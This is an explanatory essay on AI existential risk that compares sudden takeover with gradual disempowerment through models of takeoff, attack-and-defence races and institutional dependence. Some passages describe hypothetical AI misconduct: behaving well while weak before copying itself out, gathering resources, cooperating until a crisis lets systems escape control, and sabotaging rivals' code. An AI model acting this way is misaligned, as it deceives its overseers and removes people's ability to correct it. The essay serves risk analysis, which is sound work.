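# Sudden AI Takeover and Gradual Disempowerment: How Far the Two Risks Exclude Each Other

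## What are the two scenarios, and which features set them apart?

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, the extinction of humanity or a permanent and drastic loss of its prospects. Researchers who worry that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause such a catastrophe usually have one of two scenarios in mind. In the older one, sudden takeover, an AI system becomes far more capable than people within a short time and seizes control of the world. In the newer one, gradual disempowerment, people lose control without anyone seizing it. Firms, governments and individuals hand more and more work and decisions to AI systems because the systems perform better, and at some point people no longer have the means to take these back.

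Both scenarios end with people no longer in charge, but the paths there differ in several ways. Treating these differences as one causes a good deal of confusion.

### A takeover and a slide

Suppose that a company has a system that does AI research about as well as its own staff. The company has it build a successor, which does the same work faster, and after six weeks the company has a system that outperforms every human expert at every intellectual task, though little has changed in the outside world. The system's goal is slightly different from the one its makers intended. The standard illustration, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a superintelligent machine (one far beyond the best human minds) whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine isn't hostile to people, but they might switch it off, and they use land, energy and metal that could become paperclips.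 So it behaves well while it is weak, copies itself to outside computers, gathers money and equipment, and acts against them once it expects to win.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces stories like this to two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a highly intelligent system may have an absurd goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), people who argue for this scenario rarely spell out the physical steps and instead present disaster as the default result of building a superintelligence. Chin's own diagram, in which the system makes bioweapons and drones and humanity dies out, comes from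 a work of fiction.

The other scenario can be illustrated with a cup of coffee, an example from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). People in rich countries can reliably buy one because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas keep a long supply chain running, mostly for their wages, and because the buyers earn wages too. Kulveit and colleagues ask what happens to this arrangement once AI does the work. Suppose one roasting company lets an AI system choose its suppliers and set its prices. It saves money and takes customers from a competitor that still pays people to do this, so the competitor switches to AI or closes. Over several years the growers, shippers and cafés face the same pressure, and they too switch to AI or close. Meanwhile, the buyer has lost a job to another AI system and lives on a government payment. The government now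 raises most of its revenue from AI companies, so it has less reason to care what the buyer thinks. Coffee may still arrive every morning, but the people who drink it have no say in whether that continues, and no way to object if the land one day earns more as a site for data centres.

No AI system in the coffee story disobeys anyone. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a newsletter commentary on the work of Kulveit and colleagues, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that gradual disempowerment can happen even if the AI systems are aligned (their goals match those of the people they work for), follow their instructions, and never revolt or collude.

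### The vocabulary

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months and a slow one lasts years or more, but usage varies, and "slow" is especially misleading. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives Bostrom's cut-offs as minutes to days for fast, months to years for moderate, and decades to centuries for slow. Few of today's forecasters mean anything like decades when they say slow. Tom Davidson, who built a model of AI progress around computing power, expects about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with clearly superhuman systems within another year. The blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous at every point, though you still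 would not want to ski down it. A takeoff can therefore be gradual, in the sense of having no jumps, without being slow. The speed of takeoff is also separate from how soon human-level AI arrives, since AI could reach that level next year and then improve smoothly, or reach it in 2060 and then improve explosively.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else if it chooses. Whether a lead is decisive depends on the situation. An encyclopedia-style entry, *Decisive strategic advantage*, gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough now. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. A state with a large nuclear arsenal can threaten to ruin the world without being able to run it, and an AI system might likewise cause a catastrophe without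 ever holding a decisive strategic advantage.

An outcome is unipolar if one agent or power dominates the future, and multipolar if several powerful agents coexist, whether they compete or cooperate. The extreme case of unipolarity is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

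On Bostrom's account, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that no one can challenge, or a moral code that enforces itself. If the code tells its followers to favour one another and they can detect cheats, joining is to everyone's advantage, so everyone joins. If it also prescribes enough, humanity acts as a unit without a ruler. The inhabitants of a singleton may pursue different aims, as the citizens of a liberal democracy do, and a machine singleton might enforce a few background rules and remain almost undetectable in daily life. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. The term describes how a world is organised and leaves open how it got that way, so a takeover by one AI system would produce a singleton, and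 an enforceable treaty might too.

Some other terms recur in the debate. The lag is the time by which the second developer or system trails the first, and people disagree about how much lag makes a lead decisive. Competitive selection occurs when actors that give up human interests for an advantage outgrow or replace those that do not, as the automated roaster did. Multi-agent conflict means costly fighting, threats or failed bargaining between powerful AI systems or those who run them. Lock-in is a state of affairs, good or bad, that nobody can change any longer. In statistics, risks compete when one event prevents another, as a fatal heart attack prevents a death from cancer. Definitions alone cannot settle whether takeover and disempowerment compete in this way, because that is a question about probability.

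### Four features in two bundles

In a sudden takeover, one dominant agent intentionally seizes control, quickly and in a single event. In gradual disempowerment, small losses of control add up slowly across many agents, none of which intends to seize it. The scenarios differ in speed, number of agents, intention, and whether control is lost at once or bit by bit, but these four features need not occur together.

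Chin nearly separates the two scenarios by scoring six catastrophic AI risks on seven dimensions. "Sudden loss of control" is scored as single-agent and linear, meaning that a direct chain of causes leads to the harm. "Gradual loss of control" is scored as unintentional, multi-agent and non-linear, with feedback loops and cascades. Speed is not one of the seven dimensions, although Chin describes the sudden scenario as one in which AI "rapidly" becomes superintelligent. The sudden scenario's score for intent is "variable", because in Chin's view the system need only be competent enough to make and execute plans that end in catastrophe. The paperclip machine, for example, intends to take control but does not intend harm for its own sake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also divides the danger into a catastrophic route and a gradual loss of agency, and it does not require hostility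 on either route. Malice therefore does little to distinguish the two scenarios, which differ in whether an AI intends to seize control.

Chin's historical analogies show how easily the features grouped under each scenario can occur separately. For the sudden case, Chin uses the coup in Chile on 11 September 1973, when the armed forces overthrew Salvador Allende six months after his coalition had raised its share of the vote to 44%, and began 17 years of dictatorship. For the gradual case, Chin uses the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when one large sell order set off a wave of selling by high-frequency trading algorithms. Almost $1 trillion of value on the US stock market vanished and largely returned in under half an hour. Chin calls this gradual because the move to automated trading had taken years. That is reasonable, but it means the crash combines a slow build-up, many agents and no intention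 with a very sudden event at the end. The quick recovery also makes it a poor guide to anything permanent.

Speed and the number of agents can also vary independently, so a fast scenario can involve many agents. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines several ways for humanity to die out in which "no single source of human or automated agency is the cause". In one of them, the "flash economy", a breakthrough lets several systems become superintelligent over a few months, which is unprecedentedly quick but slow enough for the new abilities to spread among them. To avoid conflict, groups of systems divide the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors. In the first year many people get free housing and food. By the second year they depend on the machine economy, and any state that tries to slow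 it down falls behind. The machines then gradually use up farmland, drinking water and other things that people need and machines do not.

Kokotajlo (2019) describes the opposite combination, a slow takeoff with a single winner, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. The post argues against a common view that AI will grow continuously and across many projects, as industry did in the Industrial Revolution, with coalitions forming to check any front-runner. In his scenario, many AI systems spread through the economy, then one buys more hardware, puts more effort into improving itself, and pulls ahead until it can defeat all opposition. "Soft takeoff" here means something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took about eighty years, a soft takeoff would take between ten months and eight years, so it could still be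 quick. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later called one of the key arguments in his original post importantly flawed and offered an improved version. The slow, unipolar case is therefore a serious possibility, but the argument for it is shakier than its place in a table suggests.

| | One dominant agent | Several powerful agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** (days to months) | One system goes from human level to superintelligence in a world much like today's and takes over (the paperclip machine) | Several systems become superintelligent within months and divide the world between them (Critch's flash economy) |
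| **Slow** (years or more) | AI spreads through the economy, then one system pulls ahead and defeats the rest (Kokotajlo) | Firms, states and individuals hand over their work and decisions to many systems, and nobody seizes control (Kulveit and colleagues) |

Scenarios in the same cell of this table can differ in what the AI systems intend. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has described a slow, many-agent future in which the systems want power. They spread through society for years and cooperate, because people would shut down any that did not. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster throws institutions into disorder, and people cannot regain control. For the first ten years, that story and the coffee story could look identical from the outside.

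### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh concentrates on whether the loss is one event or an accumulation. She starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 definition of catastrophe as a single decisive event, not a combination of events that is bad in sum. Ord wrote that a true existential catastrophe "must by its very nature be the decisive moment of human ...". Kasirzadeh thinks this leaves something out, and she compares two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, the risk from superintelligence is that abrupt, large-scale events will cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller and less severe disruptions build up over time and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

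She finds three differences between them. Decisive risk comes from a single superintelligence, while accumulative risk comes from many AI systems causing local trouble. A superintelligence reaches into every part of society, whereas the local troubles spread along particular paths, such as from deepfakes to elections or from automated trading to pensions. The decisive disaster accelerates in one direction with nothing to check it, while the accumulative one grows as many disturbances interact and society becomes less able to correct itself.

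Her illustration, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack knocks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, years of disinformation make a joint response impossible, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

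Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread everywhere but not why it would last, and the world economy did recover from the pandemic. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an argument for existential risk has to show how humanity's options become permanently unavailable. In the takeover story, the winner prevents any recovery, and in the coffee story, people lose the bargaining power they might have used to recover. The weakest point of the perfect storm is that it has no comparable mechanism to make the collapse permanent.

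Ord's definition may not fully exclude slow disasters. It rules out a mere sum of bad events, and Kasirzadeh's objection applies there, but "decisive" need not mean "abrupt". Mowshowitz distinguishes the time when everyone dies from the time when humanity has no way out left, and a gradual decline can include the second moment even if nobody notices it. If that moment counts as the decisive one, gradual disempowerment could satisfy Ord's wording.

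Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment are different, though writers often merge them. Kasirzadeh's path ends in a trigger and a collapse. The path that Kulveit and colleagues describe needs neither, and on one version of it output keeps growing and the economy appears to thrive throughout. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, puts both in one class of gradual scenarios. Chin defines gradual loss of control by a triggering event but charts it with a disempowerment story that lacks one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) extends "accumulative" further to include the concentration of power, although that could end with a single dominant power rather than a collapse. The difference matters in practice because someone watching for blackouts and riots would see nothing wrong in the coffee story.

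"Gradual" also wrongly suggests that there is plenty of time. Mowshowitz notes that the process is gradual only compared with the standard takeover story, and that it may take just a few years. He cites Benjamin Todd's estimate of perhaps 5 to 10 years, and thinks the point of no return could come sooner. He also quotes a researcher known as Davidad, who in 2025 put an irrecoverable loss of control 1 to 5 years away and extinction 10 to 20 years away, partly because robotics is hard. These are guesses, and nobody has a model that would justify much precision. Still, if Todd's range is about right, a country that votes every five years would have one or two elections in which to respond.

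## What would let one system pull ahead of all others?

A sudden takeover by one system requires it to get far ahead of all others, and most technologies never give anyone such a lead. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial machinery at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the blueprints abroad. People who expect AI to be different usually start from an argument that is about sixty years old.

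### The classic argument

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Researchers now usually call the process recursive self-improvement.

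Good's argument explains how machines might become very capable, but a whole industry could go through an intelligence explosion together. For one system to pull ahead, its improvements have to stay private. Suppose a company's system finds a way to train its successor with half the computing power. If the company sells the method or rents out the system to anyone, its competitors soon get most of the benefit. If it keeps the method secret, it can use the saved computing power to find the next improvement. *Paths to singleton*, an essay classifying the ways one agent might come to control everything, describes a leading project that eventually stops maximising its wealth and puts all its machine labour into improving itself. That could work if the most valuable knowledge isn't for sale anywhere. The leader may also find it easier to hire, since the best researchers tend to prefer the most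 advanced project. A system that broke into other people's computers could grow without paying for hardware.

A big lead then has to become a decisive strategic advantage. Strong people rarely take everything from weaker ones, partly because conquest is expensive and partly because a weaker person's most valuable asset is often their skill, which a conqueror can't easily use. But an AI system that captures a data centre can fill it with copies of itself and run it as well as the previous owner did. The owner might rig the machines to become useless on capture, so that conquest would have little value except as a threat.

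Finally, a dominant system has both the means and a reason to stop anyone else from catching up, since an equal could frustrate its plans. *Paths to singleton* concludes that a world of several powers can become a world of one but never change back. If so, only the fastest route to dominance matters, because whoever gets there first blocks the other routes. But the claim of permanence rests on little more than the winner's incentive and its power at the moment of victory.

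### Does a lead grow by itself?

In late 2008, the economist Hanson and the AI theorist Yudkowsky argued online about whether generally intelligent AI systems would improve themselves very quickly, a process known as "foom". In *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) identified the key issue as returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra ability a system gains by using its present ability to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms.

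A toy equation shows why this matters for the number of winners. Suppose a system's ability, I, grows at the rate c × I^r. The constant c sets the pace, and r describes the returns. The higher r is, the more a system's present ability speeds up its next improvement. Suppose also that a second system follows the same curve three months behind.

Suppose one system is three months behind another. If r is exactly 1, ability grows exponentially. If it doubles every three months, the leader stays twice as able as the follower. The absolute gap widens, but the follower still reaches each level three months after the leader. If r is below 1, the follower catches up in relative terms. With r at one half and both systems starting from nothing, ability grows with the square of time, so the leader is 1.8 times as able as the follower after one year and only 1.05 times as able after ten. If r is above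 1, the leader's relative lead grows. With r at 2 and a pace that would take the leader's ability to infinity at the end of month 12, the leader is 4 times as able as the follower at the end of month 11 and 31 times as able three days before the end of month 12. Chips and electricity would run out long before ability became infinite, but a short period of such growth might be enough for the leader to pull ahead of all others.

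Self-improvement therefore need not turn a small lead into a large one. The equation also omits learning between the two systems. Yudkowsky devotes a section of the same report to whether an explosion would be local to one project or spread across many. Real laboratories are somewhere in between, because they keep some secrets but also read each other's papers and hire each other's staff.

### A race between attack and defence

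Even a growing lead may not be large enough to win. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, deal with this in a draft paper by modelling a race between one system's attack and another's defence. They imagine two AI systems that seek power, make plans and understand the world well enough to pursue them. They describe the race with four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time runs from the moment a system comes into existence until it is pursuing its goals on its own and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence. Takeoff in this sense can end well before superintelligence, so the word covers less than it usually does.
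- Lag time is the gap between the start of the first system's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- Attack time is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an action that permanently disempowers an undefended rival.
- Defence time is how long a system needs after takeoff to protect itself against such an attack.

The first system can strike once its takeoff time and attack time have passed. The second is safe once the lag, its own takeoff time and its defence time have passed. If both takeoffs last equally long, the first system wins when

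takeoff + attack < lag + takeoff + defence.

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out, which leaves

attack < lag + defence.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 20, and the defender is 15 days behind the attacker. If takeoff lasts 60 days, the attack is ready on day 90 and the defence on day 95, so the outcome is unipolar. If takeoff lasts 600 days, they are ready on days 630 and 635, and the first system still wins by five days. If the defence takes only 10 days, it is ready five days before the attack however long takeoff lasts, and the outcome is multipolar. The system that starts first has an advantage, since a defender that works as fast as its attacker still loses.

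Nobody knows exactly how long an attack, a defence or the lag will take, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also work with probabilities. One system is certain to win if either the defence or the lag takes longer than the attack, which is the case in four of the six possible rankings of the three times. As an illustration, they imagine someone who is confident that the lag will last months, that attacks and defences will take days, and that a defence will take about half as long as an attack.

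| Longest to shortest | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | One winner |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | One winner |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | One winner |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | One winner |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends on the sum of lag and defence |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the sum of lag and defence |

The first four rows add up to 0.92, which is a lower bound because a leader might also win in some of the remaining cases. It isn't a forecast, and 0.90 of the 0.92 comes from the two rows in which the lag is the longest of the three times. Someone who thinks it would take a year to disable a rival permanently would put most of the probability in the last two rows and get a much smaller bound.

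The same reasoning works with full probability distributions. If the three times follow independent bell curves, each with a standard deviation of five days, the first system has a 72% chance of winning in the example with a 20-day defence and a 28% chance in the example with a 10-day defence. With a lag of about 60 days, an attack of about 6 and a defence of about 3, it is practically certain to win.

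It is hard to establish whether an attack takes days. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on research into computer security, where attackers seem to have the advantage as long as both sides invest little. Suppose the attacker and the defender each find one flaw in the defender's software. The flaws are probably different, and the attacker needs only the one that the defender missed. If the defender invests enough to find nearly all the flaws, the advantage may shift to the defender. From this, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that defence will take longer than attack, which would make the lag irrelevant.

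But disabling a rival for good takes much more than breaking into its computers. A company may have offline copies of its system, and it also has lawyers, police and perhaps an army on its side. Overcoming all of these could take far longer than finding a software flaw. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also don't apply their model to a conflict between an AI system and humanity, because they expect that to look more like a conventional war. A unipolar result in the model means that one AI system has beaten another, and taking control from people would be a further step.

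### What happens when the assumptions go

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein list eight assumptions behind the inequality. There are only two systems. The first can attack but not defend, and the second can defend but not attack. Each acts as soon as it can. Each knows whether it is first or second. An attack succeeds if and only if the other side hasn't finished its defence. There is a single round, neither system knows what the other has chosen to do, and they can't avoid the conflict by bargaining. The paper relaxes the first four in detail and discusses the rest more briefly.

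If the systems can choose whether to fight, the leader will weigh the value of winning (W), the value of a failed attack (F) and the value of not attacking (N). Attacking is better when the probability of success is above (N − F) / (W − F). With made-up values of 100 for winning, 10 for not attacking and 0 for failing, the leader attacks at any chance above 10%. If retaliation for a failed attack lowers F to −90, the leader needs a chance of at least 53%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect winning to be worth far more than either alternative, so they think a leader will almost always attack unless failure would be very bad. The defender's choice is easier, since it should defend if it sees any chance of finishing in time.

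Letting the second system attack as well makes little difference, because its attack works only if its attack time plus its lag is shorter than the leader's defence time, and the leader may strike first. Doubt about which system is ahead matters more. If a system might be second, its attack is less likely to succeed and leaving itself undefended is riskier, so both systems lean towards defence.

With three or more systems, the leader must divide its effort to beat all the others. If every rival needed the same time to defend itself and the leader could attack them all at once, only the nearest rival would matter, since the others started later. Extra rivals make the leader's task harder when they take up its resources, or when they are built differently, so that it needs a new plan for each.

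The cancellation also requires that both takeoffs last equally long. Suppose the second system's takeoff takes six days longer, perhaps because its makers spend them making it safe. Those days count as extra lag. The comparison in the multipolar example then changes from 30 days against 15 + 10 to 30 against 15 + 10 + 6, so the leader wins by a day.

In the model, a finished defence holds forever. If real defences don't, a leader that fails could try again a few months later with better tools, and a multipolar outcome might be only temporary. Bargaining would make a multipolar outcome more likely to last if the systems could trust each other to keep an agreement.

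### Does a fast takeoff produce a single winner?

If the model is roughly right, a fast takeoff does not by itself mean that one system will win, though people often infer that it does. Two systems could go from human level to far beyond it in a week and still hold each other in check, if they started an hour apart and could defend themselves quickly. Even a takeoff of several years could have a single winner if the second system started six months late.

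Bostrom argued in 2014 that the shape of the takeoff matters, because the distance between projects would tend to grow if progress started slowly and then sped up. The simple model leaves out this distance and uses only the times. There are reasons to think Bostrom was at least partly right.

One system could pull ahead because attack and defence times probably shrink as systems become more capable, while the lag between two companies may stay the same. In the multipolar example, the attack takes 30 days, the lag is 15 and the defence takes 10, so the leader loses. If both systems work twice as fast, the attack takes 15 days and the defence 5, and the leader wins because 15 is less than 15 + 5. As both sides get faster still, almost any lag is enough for the leader to win. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who think that several AI systems would be safer for people than one, use the same effect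 to show how slowing both sides can stop the leader from winning. With an attack time of 100, a defence time of 50 and a lag of 51, the leader just wins. If scarce resources make both sides take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 and the defence 75, and the leader loses because 150 is more than 51 + 75.

Another reason is that strength may decide fights, and not only who is ready first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that the shape of the takeoff matters again if each side has some probability of winning that depends on its capabilities. A simple formula from the economics of conflict sets the leader's chance of winning equal to its share of the two sides' combined resources. Suppose that the lag is always four weeks and that each side's resources double at regular intervals:

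| Resources double every | Leader's advantage | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 52 weeks | 1.05 to 1 | 51% |
| 4 weeks | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 week | 16 to 1 | 94% |

A four-week lead matters very little when progress is slow but is close to decisive when progress is very fast. So there is a reasonable argument that a fast takeoff would produce a single winner, provided that the lead doesn't shrink as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo changed his mind about whether it would shrink.

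### Can a slow takeoff produce one too?

Kokotajlo's 2019 argument for a single winner in a slow takeoff started from military history. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest nation could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. One can picture the Germany of 1939 arriving in 1910, or an ironclad steamship meeting the best fleet of 1850. At the pace he assumes, 10 to 100 times that of the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give the same advantage as a 30-year lead did then. Technology companies often have leads of that size.

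Keeping the lead also seemed possible, because a company has far fewer people who could leak its secrets than a national economy does, and it needs to keep those secrets for only a few years. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its own bomb four years after the United States did. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that, given this kind of takeoff, some project would be able to take over the world.

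*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdraws the earlier argument's step about keeping the lead, because that step confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. It compares the leader and the follower to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway. The distance between them grows, but a car that entered three seconds ahead is still only three seconds ahead at the top. The same holds for AI projects if each keeps all its discoveries to itself. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which the follower can also use, the lead in time shrinks dramatically.

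A project with 100 secret ideas is about a year ahead if its field produces 100 ideas a year, but only about five weeks ahead if the field produces 1,000. On Kokotajlo's revised view, keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century. In the attack-and-defence model, the lag would then fall as progress speeds up, which favours several winners.

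Kokotajlo didn't give up the conclusion entirely. He still believes that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough for anyone who managed to keep it. He also thinks a company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano had agreed that a major nation might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but not that a company might. Kokotajlo answers that a company could take over the US government from inside without fighting a war, through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks, perhaps after its own AI systems had taken over the company. Still, by the time of the review, he had moved some way from the slow, single-winner case, of which he was the best-known defender. The scenario he found most plausible was a version of Christiano's, in which many AI systems turn on people.

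How much a lead shrinks depends on what AI speeds up. If it speeds up all of society equally, including spying, hiring and copying, then a one-year lead in a world moving 100 times faster is as hard to get as a hundred-year lead is today. If it speeds up research while people still change jobs and steal secrets at the usual rate, a lead lasts longer relative to progress. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, so a faster takeoff is somewhat more likely to produce a single winner, though nobody can say how much more likely.

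Secrecy also costs money. A project that sells nothing still has to buy chips and electricity, and in an explosively growing economy its savings soon become small compared with the revenue of rivals that do sell. It could sell a service without revealing how the service works, as Google does with its search engine. A government can fund a secret project more easily, because it can tax the entire economy. A state, or a company backed by one, therefore seems more likely to pull ahead gradually than a company on its own.

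### The case for several winners, and the reply

In the talk *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, Millidge (2025) calls a future with one all-powerful system "AI monotheism" and a future with many competing systems "AI polytheism", which he thinks people have neglected. In one comparison, he notes that plankton compete fiercely in a nearly uniform ocean, yet no single species has wiped out the rest. When one species does very well, the others evolve to counter it specifically, and its advantage shrinks.

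The way AI is built today gives more direct reasons to expect several winners. If a new system takes three to six months to train, a project with a three-month lead can complete at most one round of self-improvement before a competitor starts the same round. In older arguments, the machine thinks at the speed of a computer processor, taking billions of steps a second. Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, produce at most a few thousand pieces of words a second, and the larger ones are slower. Several laboratories also compete closely, so none has much of a lead to exploit. An intelligent system might find better algorithms overnight, but power stations and chip factories would still take months or years to build.

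Returns may also be diminishing, with r below 1 in the toy equation. Each successive cut of the same size in a language model's prediction error takes several times the resources of the last. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small cut in error may bring a large gain in useful ability. The overall pace of progress isn't a clean measure of returns either, because spending and staff have grown along with the results.

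Even if one project gets far ahead in intelligence, it still has to turn that lead into power before its rivals catch up, and some ways of doing this are slow. Elections happen every few years, and it would probably take more than a few months to earn enough to buy most of the world's computing power. Sabotage would be quicker. A leader that got into a rival's systems could plant small errors in the code or in the model itself, and the rival might take months to notice. Several AI systems could also band together against the strongest. In strategy games like Civilization, a player who gets ahead of computer opponents usually keeps growing until they win, because more land brings more cities, science and soldiers, but human opponents see this coming and form an alliance.

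However, today's timetable for improving AI may not last. A system that learned on the job, as people do, would not have to wait for a new training run, and programmers can already change the software around a model far faster than they can retrain it. Size may also hinder AI less than it hinders human organisations. Large companies and empires suffer from internal rivalry and poor communication, whereas copies of one system would share their goals and could pass information to each other directly and very quickly. The leading system might then keep growing well past the size at which these problems would slow a human organisation.

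Readers of Millidge's talk raised a different objection. One compared an AI system that acquires more chips to a zombie horde, because each new chip runs another copy that goes after still more chips. Another thought that a group of advanced AI systems might cooperate so well that people would experience them as a single agent, much as a town seems something like one organism to a wild animal that wanders in. In that case, there could be several winners under the attack-and-defence model while people in practice faced one opponent.

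## How could many competing AI systems erode human control without a takeover?

Suppose several companies and governments run AI systems of similar strength, each system does roughly what its owner asks, and none ever gets far enough ahead to beat the others. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could still lose control permanently in such a world, which many would consider a good outcome. Their argument has six claims, starting with why people have any control now.

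### What keeps institutions on people's side

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, governments and cultures mostly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will. They call this alignment, a word that AI researchers usually apply to single AI systems, and treat it as a matter of degree. They don't claim that existing institutions are just. Markets, for example, serve any demand that comes with money, including the demand that sustains human trafficking.

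They next claim that people keep institutions aligned in two ways. Explicit control is what people do on purpose to steer an institution, such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or refusing to work for it. Implicit control exists because institutions can't run without people. For example, a government that wants its police to fire on a crowd needs the officers to obey, and some of them have relatives in the crowd. A sensible government knows this and never gives the order, so the officers have limited what it does without voting or protesting.

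Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit control may matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen an institution without it. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. People therefore decide most of what the economy produces and do most of the work of producing it. Culture also depends on people. A belief that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear when that community loses out to others, which limits how harmful a successful belief can be.

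Implicit control limits how badly institutions can treat people over the long run, but the limit appears to be loose. States that depended entirely on human soldiers and clerks have still seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide.

The third claim is that both kinds of control weaken once institutions need people less. Strikes don't hurt a company that has no workers, and an industry that people are ashamed to work in can use AI instead. A boycott matters less when the boycotters hold a smaller share of the money. Explicit control therefore often works only because of implicit control.

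The fourth claim is that AI systems may follow bad incentives more effectively than people do. Suppose an app earns more when its users sleep less. A human team might try ten designs a month, and a designer might refuse to work on the most harmful ones. An AI system could try ten thousand designs in that time, and it would refuse only if its owner wanted it to.

### From wages to taxes to opinions

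The fifth claim is that the economy, the state and culture affect one another, so a loss of control in one spreads to the others. For example, the government of an invented country raises 100 billion a year, 80 billion from ordinary people and 20 billion from companies. After AI takes over most of the work, the government raises 200 billion, 185 billion from AI companies and 15 billion from people. If people had stopped paying taxes before the change, the government would have lost four-fifths of its revenue, but now it would lose less than a tenth.

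Kulveit and colleagues compare such a country to a rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income instead of taxing its citizens. Citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its money to keep the elite and the army loyal. The authoritarian governments of South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, needed skilled workers, so they invested in education and the rule of law, and both countries became democracies about two generations later.

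The comparison with oil states may overstate or understate the risk. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so a government's source of income doesn't settle how it behaves. But even the richest oil state needs people to serve as soldiers, police and clerks. AI might replace those people as well, which would remove the risk of a mutiny and make an uprising much easier to predict and stop. Laws could also become too complex for people to use without an AI system, which would weaken another way to resist the state.

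In the invented country, people who have lost their wages ask for a basic income, and the government grants it. This solves the immediate problem, but it gives the government economic power over the people it pays, and a protester may worry about losing next month's payment. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. People have given up leverage over the economy and now rely on the government to treat them well when it has less reason to.

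Meanwhile, people in this country get much of their news, advice and companionship from AI systems, whose makers would like less regulation. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence politicians and public attitudes, and AI companies could do the same with much better tools. Voters might ask the government to regulate what AI systems tell them, but then the government would decide what people may hear. They might instead demand more referendums, but these would expose the government more directly to whatever has been shaping public opinion. Each remedy would rely more on an institution that is becoming less dependent on people.

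These remedies carry a risk of burden-shifting, but they can still be useful. How much leverage a basic income gives the government depends on who can stop the payments. A payment that a minister can cancel is dangerous in a way that a constitutional right, or shares that people own outright, might not be. Kulveit and colleagues don't compare such designs in detail, although the practical question is mostly which design to choose.

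### Richer and less in charge

The sixth claim is that if all these institutions drift together, people end up disempowered, meaning they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy and of political decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is enormous.

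| | Today | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People's income | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of food, housing and energy | 20 | 30 | 200 |

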